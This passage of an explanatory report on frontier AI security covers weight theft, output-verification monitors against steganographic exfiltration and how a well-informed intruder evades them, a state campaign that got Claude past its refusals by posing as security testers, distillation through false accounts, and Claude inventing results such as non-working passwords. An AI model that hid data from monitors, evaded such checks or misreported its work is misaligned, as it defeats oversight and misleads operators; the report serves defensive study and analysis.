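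A score of 1, the lowest, means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Several groups may try, and if five attempts each have a 20% chance and are independent, at least one will succeed 67% of the time. RAND still uses 1 as the cut-off in its benchmarks, adding a measure against a particular attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. A developer that expects many attempts may want the measure at a lower level.

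### What a security level leaves out

RAND graded protection against theft of model weights, including attempts to copy a model by studying its outputs. It set aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate APIs, and it left attacks such as poisoned training data off its list. A security level therefore doesn't show whether monitoring works. If someone uses a stolen API key to get help with malware from a developer at SL4, the weights remain secure, but the misuse goes ahead unless another control stops it. An intruder could also silence the classifiers' alarms without touching the weights.

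Some of the measures would help the monitor anyway. Hardware protection makes logs harder for an intruder to falsify, whatever the aim of the attack, and checking servers against a known good configuration could reveal a tampered classifier. But RAND selected these measures to protect the weights, so a developer could apply them only to the servers that store the weights and leave the account records and the classifiers' settings on ordinary machines. An outsider judging the monitoring would need to know which systems the measures cover.

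RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of the research ideas behind AI models. The levels for model weights did not fit, because an employee can give away an idea in a short conversation, so the report uses a separate set. It lists 44 attack vectors, compiled with the help of 20 experts, who thought even amateurs could exploit several of them, such as misconfigured systems and careless former staff. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas, so a claim to have reached a level means little unless the company names the asset. The report keeps the same five attacker grades, since they describe the attacker's means and not the target. The grades can therefore describe attacks on a monitor equally well.

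### Is AI moving attackers up the grades?

RAND's scores estimate what was feasible in 2024. An asterisk marks attacks whose nature might change very rapidly, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) but not finding zero-days. By May 2025, however, as Thiergart noted, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

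The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the most detailed tests of whole attacks, in which models attack simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, two years after the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published the next month, reports that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts. However, the simulated network is weakly defended, and its designers planted a route through it.

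AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both medians are within the several days and $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur.

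That comparison makes the amateur look stronger than the test supports. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, which an ordinary customer can't do. It also started the models on a machine with network access, whereas RAND's amateur begins with no access to the organisation. A router fault gave the models a shortcut to protected services, and one standard Windows protection was off. But AISI thinks the models can do more than they showed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

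For monitoring, the most important limitation is that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, therefore said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. In the formula P > D + R, the test gives a rough figure for P, the delay that protection imposes, but none for detection (D) or response (R). A team on duty around the clock could stop a 15-hour attack, but a company that takes 14 days to discover an intruder, the median in Mandiant's cases, could not.

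These prices would hardly deter an amateur, so the obstacle is getting a capable model without safeguards. Models with published weights remove that obstacle because users can train away the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best of them trail closed models by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the network The Last Ones, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks.

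A stronger open model, Kimi K3, followed in July. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of AISI, tested it jointly with the institute and found that it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had managed six and seven. Another test gave models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked them to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

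Open models already seem useful against badly maintained networks, where, according to RAND's table, amateurs had a fair chance anyway. They help less with zero-days, where RAND's experts scored a lone professional at 2 and a syndicate at 4. The models that solved Zero Energy could close much of that gap, but OpenAI controls access to them and can monitor their users. If the lag holds, an open model of similar strength will appear within four to seven months of their release. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

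Even then, an amateur would not match a state. A model that can break into a network doesn't provide legal cover, an armed team or a candidate the company will hire. With the best model, an amateur might score like OC3 on some rows of the table and like OC1 on others. Some of the researchers behind the RAND scale make a similarly limited claim in an essay for the American think tank IFP, saying they expect AI to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. States can use the same models, so attackers in the higher grades will also become more capable.

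AI may also make persistent attacks cheaper. A lone hacker has limited time, so attacking many companies at random often makes more sense than spending weeks on one. At $168 a run, the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker would pay for 59 runs. If such prices held outside the laboratory, the attacker could direct all 59 at one company, or attack 59 companies with the persistence that a human team reserves for its main target. Companies that few attackers care about would then lose some of the protection they get from being unimportant.

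Defenders can use the same tools. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but it gives no figure to compare with the attackers' gains. Defenders with access to the best closed models also have a head start until open models catch up, although that period has become shorter. They benefit only if they fix the flaws they find, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same ones. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take offline any old systems they can't update or monitor.

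Repairs don't protect against a bribed employee or help a security team notice that someone has already got in. Models could help with detection by sorting alarms, which would shorten D and R while other models shorten P. Zero Energy could not measure this race between attackers and defenders because nobody was defending the network. AISI said in May that it was developing tests with active defences.

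## Theft of the weights

A security team that finds an intruder can lock them out, restore altered files and change the passwords, but it can't get back weights already copied. Logins, classifiers, stored exchanges and bans only affect people who use the model through the developer's service, so someone who runs a copy on other computers avoids all of them.

This argument assumes that the thief can run the model and remove the refusals the developer trained into it while the model is still worth using. The refusals are the easiest obstacle to overcome, since a thief can train them away just as users of published models do. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

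### What a thief needs besides the weights

RAND says a thief also needs the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into) and computing power for inference. In 2024 it put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief would probably pay more, because a large service spreads the cost of each computer over many customers.

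A thief needs far fewer computers than the developer, because the developer serves millions of people. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and each AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. Eleven chips can hold the model, so two servers with eight chips each would be enough for a small group of users. A state or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent two servers. Attackers can also use servers they have hacked. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Google's analysts have seen criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models at the victim's expense. One case involved a Chinese espionage group.

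The architecture is a smaller obstacle. RAND considers it harder to protect than the weights because it takes up little space, many employees need to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. An unusual architecture might force the thief to write new software, which would delay the first use of the model but probably not prevent it.

How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on how soon similar models become openly available. AISI estimated that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Someone who steals a newly released model for hacking therefore has about that long before others can download a similar one. The lead is longer if the developer is still using the model only internally. When the lead ends, the stolen copy works as well as before, but defenders have had time to prepare for models of that strength.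 The lag may be longer or shorter for other dangerous abilities.

### Theft, release and stolen ideas

A developer that publishes its weights gives up monitoring too, and some of the largest companies in the industry think publishing them is often worthwhile. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged the risks but argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. When Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, for example, closed models' safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked the work, so it used open models.

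Theft, like a public release, gives an attacker an unmonitored copy of the model, but it gives defenders nothing. Before a planned release, a developer can test the model and decide to withhold it. A thief may take a model that the developer judged too dangerous to release, and defenders may not know to prepare for it. If the thief posts the weights online, defenders can use them too, but so can any other attacker.

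Stolen research ideas are less immediately useful than stolen weights because the thief still has to train a model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Stolen ideas therefore mainly help organisations that can already build large models, whereas anyone with a few suitable servers can use stolen weights. But ideas are harder to protect, and a good one may improve several generations of models. The developer can't monitor models built with stolen ideas either, since they belong to someone else from the start.

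### Nine routes to the weights

RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories:

| Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Uses a software flaw to run a program on the company's machines. |
| Compromising existing credentials | Gets hold of a genuine login, or extends what a login allows. |
| Undermining access control | Defeats the system that checks logins, so that it no longer keeps intruders out. |
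| Bypassing the main security system | Finds a badly configured system, a less secure copy or a weaker way to log in. |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploits flaws in machine-learning software, or imitates the model by studying its outputs. |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaches isolated networks, taps communications or picks up signals that equipment gives off. |
| Unauthorised physical access | Gets to the equipment in person or plants a device, or in the extreme case uses armed force. |
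| Supply chain attacks | Gets in through a supplier of equipment, code or services. |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, extorts or plants people, or exploits access that the organisation has approved. |

Strong protection against one category of attack does little against the others. Monitoring customers' requests covers only a small part of the list, mainly the AI-specific attacks that arrive as prompts. Staff would have to notice the other attacks in server logs, door records or their colleagues' behavior.

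### Known leaks

By early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both companies had already given the files to outsiders, and in each case one of those outsiders apparently passed them on.

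Smaller models have been easier to reach. In December 2023, researchers at Lasso Security found at least 1,500 API keys exposed on Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*. The keys gave the researchers access to more than 700 business accounts and more than 10,000 private models. Of these keys, 655 also allowed changes to the files, so a criminal could have tampered with models as well as copied them.

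The most recent case is Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other firms. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two break-ins. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. In the second, intruders attacked a cloud provider on 23 October, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day and ran their own program there. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the first intruders reached some partly built models. According to Inc. Russia, Fireworks listed model weights among the data compromised in the second break-in. Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on the day those intruders reached its machines, far sooner than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, but it still lost customers' data.

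RAND's experts noted that state attacks seldom become public, so the lack of a confirmed theft from a leading developer is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Using the size of the weights

A password fits in one line of text, but the weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes. If the developer limits how fast data can leave its network, an intruder needs a long time to copy them. The time in seconds is

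*t* = 8*S* / *r*

where *S* is the size in bytes and *r* is the rate in bits per second. The table applies this to an invented 2-terabyte model. Compression shortens the transfer, so the last column assumes that the thief shrinks the files to a quarter of their size, probably at some cost in quality.

| Outbound limit | 2 terabytes | Compressed to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
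| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

In the formula P > D + R, the limit increases P, the delay. The uncompressed transfer would take longer than 14 days if the limit were below about 13 megabits a second, and longer than the 122-day median for espionage if it were below 1.5. If the thief compressed the files to a quarter of their size, the limits would have to be a quarter as high, and they would have to be lower still to give the developer time to respond. At 1 megabit a second, copying the full files would take about six months, and by then an open model with similar hacking skills might already be available.

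The limit has to apply to the whole network. If 10,000 servers may each send 1 megabit a second, together they can send 10 gigabits a second, and an attacker can again send out the 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the files out on a portable drive.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes them as a way to stop anyone from taking the complete weights. Anthropic listed them with other measures, including a rule that two people must authorise certain actions, and said the package protected against non-state attackers. Its security policy also did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders under state pressure, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*.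 The post disputes whether the company met even this standard.

In 2025 the rate limits were not yet as low as Anthropic wanted. In a statement reproduced by the website AI for Less Suffering, the company said it expected that copying the weights unnoticed would eventually be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. In 2026 it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which completely closes many routes for taking data out. Anthropic does not appear to have published its current rate limit or said whether copying the weights unnoticed is now as difficult as it expected.

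### When the answers carry the weights

Servers that answer customers have to send data out. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 terabytes of text a day, or an average of 370 megabits a second. A limit of 1 megabit a second would shut the service down, while a limit high enough to serve customers would let 2 terabytes out in half a day. An intruder who controls these servers could therefore try to send the weights out as part of the answers.

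Simple filters can catch answers that consist of long strings of numbers or improbable text, but not steganography, which hides data inside ordinary-looking messages. A model often has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and the intruder can encode data in the choice between them to send it to an accomplice posing as a customer.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model really made those choices. For each token, a model calculates the probability of every candidate, and the server draws one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore draw the same tokens.

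In one design, the server that connects customers to the model logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated verification server picks a random sample and checks each token against the one the seed should have produced. It can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating the text. The security team then examines large discrepancies.

Honest computers sometimes disagree, though. They may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the result when two tokens are almost tied. In the experiments this left the choice open for about 2% of tokens. The verifier has to accept such differences, so an intruder can hide data in them. If it accepts *Aₜ* different tokens at position *t*, the whole answer can carry at most

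Σ log₂ *Aₜ* bits

of hidden data. For example, if an answer has 1,000 tokens and the verifier accepts two tokens at 20 positions and only one everywhere else, the intruder can hide 20 bits. With a free choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same answer could carry about 16,600 bits. This limit applies to every way of hiding data, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one the intruder will use.

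Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters (individual weights), an undetected intruder could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, which would make the theft at least 200 times slower. In the invented service, 0.5% of the daily text is 20 gigabytes, so stealing 2 terabytes would take at least 100 days instead of half a day. Compressing the files to a quarter of their size would reduce that to at least 25 days.

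These numbers depend on several assumptions. The intruder may control the inference servers, but not the verification server or the log, which must be tamper-evident. The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will sample, steal the hardware, or send signals by other means, such as the timing of messages. Every outgoing message must also correspond to an incoming one. The developer therefore has to trust a few systems, which it can isolate more strictly, instead of many inference servers. If an intruder also takes over those systems, the limit no longer holds.

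False alarms are another difficulty. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. The classifier judges each token separately, so even at 0.01%, checking 1% of a trillion daily tokens would produce about a million false positives a day. Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how to combine the results into an alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that the classifier rates as dangerous. On four models, the alarm went off for at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers. It never went off for an attack by an intruder who couldn't predict the random draws, because the tokens this intruder chose were all fairly likely. The theoretical limit is based on the assumption that an intruder who exceeds it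 gets caught, but an alarm is little evidence of an intruder if honest servers set it off just as often.

Their replacement accumulates evidence over many answers. It looks at whether an answer contains a mismatch at a point where the leading tokens were not nearly tied, since rounding seldom explains those. From trusted traffic it calculates *q*, a cautious upper estimate of how often this happens in harmless answers. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

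1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it does not. The factor *λ* determines how strongly one answer counts, and the monitor sets it using earlier answers only. Harmless traffic gives the score no tendency to grow, while repeated excess mismatches compound. The monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for "nearly tied", and raises the alarm at 200. A theorem in probability limits the chance that harmless traffic will ever reach 200 to 0.5%. Possible errors in *q* add another 0.5%, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the monitoring continues.

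When the intruder couldn't predict the draws, the new test detected every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who can reconstruct the draws is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to places where uncompromised computers also produce different outputs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues detected all of this intruder's streams on one 32-billion-parameter model at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On a 30-billion-parameter model of a different design, they detected none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

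At 0.030 bits per token, the trillion-token service would leak about 3.8 gigabytes a day, so 2 terabytes would take more than 500 days, longer than most thieves would wait. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would need only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. Output verification therefore protects the weights much better than the keys that other safeguards depend on. The guarantee against false alarms holds only while prompts and software resemble those used for calibration, so a developer would have to recalibrate when they change. Both papers, which share an author at Anthropic, report experiments on open models of at most 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the systems the methods are meant to protect.

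### Fewer copies and narrower access

The developer can also make the weights harder to reach by keeping fewer copies. It has to protect every copy made for testing, backup or a hosting partner, and an intruder will look for the least secure one. Fireworks' second break-in began at a provider that hosted machines for research and development.

Most people who work with a model need only its answers, not its weight files. RAND therefore recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which let staff and programs use the weights without letting them copy the weights in full. A thief who steals an employee's login can then query the model but not copy it, and the developer can still monitor the records that the login leaves.

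Limiting which programs read the weight files also makes theft easier to detect. One more reading will hardly stand out if hundreds of programs read the files every day, but if only the loading software for the inference servers does, any other reading is grounds for immediate investigation, and few of the alarms will be false. The inference servers remain exposed because they must have the weights in memory to work. Weight enclaves, which are specially protected hardware, are meant to keep the weights secret even from someone who controls the server's software.

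### What a developer can do after a theft

If staff notice the copying before it finishes, they can disconnect the affected systems. The thief then has an incomplete set of files, which probably won't work properly. Staff still have to find out how the thief got in, because the thief might need only the missing part on a second attempt.

After a complete theft, the developer can't revoke the copy as it would an API key. Closing the public service or releasing a newer model doesn't affect the stolen copy. The developer can still find out which version the thief took, and whether they also took the architecture, keys or customer data, if it has logs that reach back to the break-in. Many companies no longer have those logs by the time they discover a patient intruder.

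Fireworks took the usual steps of hiring outside investigators, revoking compromised credentials, and notifying customers and the police. These can prevent further damage, for example when the stolen data includes a customer's key. Inc. Russia reports that the intruders obtained a key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks, and that an attacker later used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Cursor said that by 1 November it had blocked the last of the activity it found.

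If a frontier model is stolen, the people who most need a warning may be those the thief could attack with it. A developer that knows what its model can do could tell governments and software makers which abilities the thief now has, and let defenders use the same model to find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them. Cloud companies could search their servers for the copy, but they have little chance of finding it on the thief's own machines. All of this depends on whether the developer discovers the theft and is willing to disclose it.

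## Unauthorised use of a model the developer still holds

Someone can use a model under a false identity, or under their real one while concealing their purpose. The developer still holds the weights and its monitor works as designed, but its records list the wrong user or omit the real purpose. Once the developer discovers the deception, it can still cut off access, which it can't do after a theft.

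There are four main routes, and each leaves evidence in a different place:

| Route | Who the user appears to be | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | An existing customer | Changes in that customer's locations, hours or tasks |
| Access through a contractor or supplier | An approved business partner | The partner's own records of who logged in |
| A network of false accounts | Many small customers with no connection | Payment details, network addresses or timing that the accounts share |
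| A real customer with a hidden aim | An ordinary customer | Patterns across many requests |

The routes also differ in who will help the developer. The owner of a stolen key usually wants the thief caught, and a supplier wants to keep its contract, but the people behind a false account will not cooperate. Attackers can combine routes, for example by buying access from a reseller that runs false accounts.

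### Mythos Preview and a contractor's access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. Only a dozen launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations had access, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group of outsiders started using the model the day it was announced. Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, after the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

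Anthropic has confirmed only part of this. In CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company says it is investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment. It had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

The remaining details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as reported by other outlets. They described a private Discord group that included an employee of an Anthropic contractor. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, repeats the claim that the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had learned by breaking into Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published. Anthropic does not appear to have announced the outcome of its investigation,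 so these details are unconfirmed, though the live demonstration makes the access itself hard to doubt.

If the dates are right, the access lasted at least 14 days. It became public through a journalist. Anthropic may have known about it earlier, but it has said nothing to suggest that it did.

According to the sources, the group ran no hacking prompts during that time. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Even perfect classifiers for dangerous content would have had nothing to flag.

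Checking who was using the model was more likely to detect the unauthorised use. With only about 50 approved organisations, a developer can list every account and network approved to access the model and investigate access from any other. This produces few false alarms because almost nobody has a reason to trigger the check. It would still miss someone using a valid contractor login from an approved environment, and public reports don't establish whether that happened here.

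David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Simple arithmetic supports him. If 5,000 people have access and each has an independent one in 5,000 chance of passing it on, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily this leak happened.

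### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days the company mapped the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities.

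Those ten days cover the investigation. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. Detection took long enough for the group to get into several networks and collect data, and there were signs that it had passed its access on to other teams. Banning the accounts stopped Claude from doing more of the work, but it could not remove an intruder from a victim's network.

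The group had divided its attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The operators talked the model out of its refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person can work. A group that worked more slowly would have been harder to notice, but it would also have got less done.

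Anthropic inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. In its example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The human share may have been larger than estimated, because Anthropic can monitor only the use of Claude and would miss work that people did elsewhere. The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it invented some results, such as passwords that did not work.

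Outsiders can verify little of the account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes neither its evidence for blaming the Chinese state nor the technical indicators, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that would let other defenders look for the same intruder. It also sells AI models and recommends in the same document that security teams use AI for defence. But it had little to gain from inventing the detail that matters most here, that several intrusions succeeded before it intervened.

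Other customers who concealed their aims have since been caught. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse includes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts that it had found through a mix of automated safeguards and human investigation, and banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. These cases show that monitoring catches some serious attackers, including some with state backing, but the share it catches is unknown because nobody has a count of those it misses.

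### Distillation through false accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil a developer's model by buying a very large number of its answers. The competitor doesn't get the weights, but it ends up with a model that the original developer can't monitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that such a model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

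In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for this purpose:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it was after | Evidence that identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
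| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

This averages about 700 exchanges per account, which an honest heavy user could easily reach. A single prompt could also look innocent, such as a request to act as a careful data analyst. The purpose became clear only when variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

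Anthropic found the campaigns itself, and other companies corroborated some of its findings, but it does not say how long each campaign had been running. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Early detection let Anthropic observe the operation well, but MiniMax still collected millions of answers.

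Three American security agencies published a broader accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the accused companies and dates the activity to late 2024 or earlier. It claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, about four months after Anthropic had publicly named Moonshot and described its new defences. If the claim is correct, those defences did not stop a determined company from taking training data from Anthropic's newest public model.

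The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but the original R1 can't have learned from GPT-5, because R1 appeared in early 2025 and GPT-5 only in August of that year. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference, for which they give no direct evidence. The practice also occurs outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI.

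### Linking accounts to each other

When an attacker spreads the work over many accounts, the developer can group the accounts as well as the requests. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including uninterrupted use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

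In the earlier invented example, an attacker who spread 100 malicious requests across 100 accounts set off about one alarm in each, too few to stand out. If a shared payment card links the accounts, the developer can treat them as one group with 99 alarms. But 100 honest accounts at a university, each sending 1,000 requests, would together set off about 100 false alarms. The developer therefore has to compare the share of requests that set off alarms, which is almost all of the attacker's but only about one in 1,000 of the university's.

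Attackers can reduce the share of their traffic that is harmful by adding harmless requests. Anthropic found one proxy network, a reseller that passes on other people's requests, that had more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account in such a network, another took its place. The agencies describe systems that automatically reroute traffic when a provider blocks a route, so a ban may do little to disrupt the operator unless the developer can find the whole network.

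### Where monitoring has too little to go on

Small campaigns leave few patterns for a developer to detect. Lawfare mentions an attack in which someone sent 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. A network of 20,000 accounts could send that many at five queries each, and a developer can learn almost nothing about an account from five queries. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer may leave no pattern, and the developer then has to rely on the classifier that checks that answer before delivery.

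The distillers that Anthropic caught also used third-party cloud platforms, which may withhold the text of exchanges from the developer, as AWS does. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they know. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. But SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established way to share information on the scale the agencies propose, and that the advisory does not specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

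A model on a closed government network is even harder to monitor from outside. If the network has no connection to the developer, no prompts or alarms reach the developer's staff, and the government has to monitor its own users. It may do this more strictly than a company would, but the developer can't compare activity there with activity elsewhere or tell whether an official is using the model in a way the contract forbids.

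### Privacy against visibility

Some customers don't want the developer to keep their data. A hospital or law firm may have a legal duty to keep records confidential, and a developer that stores everyone's conversations becomes a more attractive target for spies. Under zero data retention, the developer can still block an openly dangerous request, but it has little data with which to recognise a campaign like GTG-1002.

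Anthropic tried to close this gap in June 2026 by requiring business users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. It dropped the requirement in September, after companies complained that the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and to give eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until it was ready. Anthropic accepted that, during that period, it would see less of what some users did with its most capable public models.

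Under the new system, Anthropic's software can still search the stored records for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. A bank with a round-the-clock security team may respond to a stolen key faster than Anthropic could, because it knows which employee should have been working, but a customer with no such team may leave the alerts unread. If the customer is the attacker, it will not report the misuse, which is also a weakness of OpenAI's similar design.

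How much this matters depends on who qualifies for the scheme. Distillers need thousands of cheap accounts, and a strict eligibility check would exclude most of those accounts. An employee who misuses a large customer's genuine account is a more plausible problem, but the employer has its own reasons to investigate.

Developers can also do part of this work without reading conversations. Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns largely from network addresses, payment details and request metadata. Keeping these records for longer than the text would help developers connect accounts, and would intrude less on privacy than keeping the text as long, although metadata can also reveal a good deal about a customer. Developers usually still need the text to work out what the people behind a group of accounts are trying to achieve.

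### Controls on accounts and suppliers

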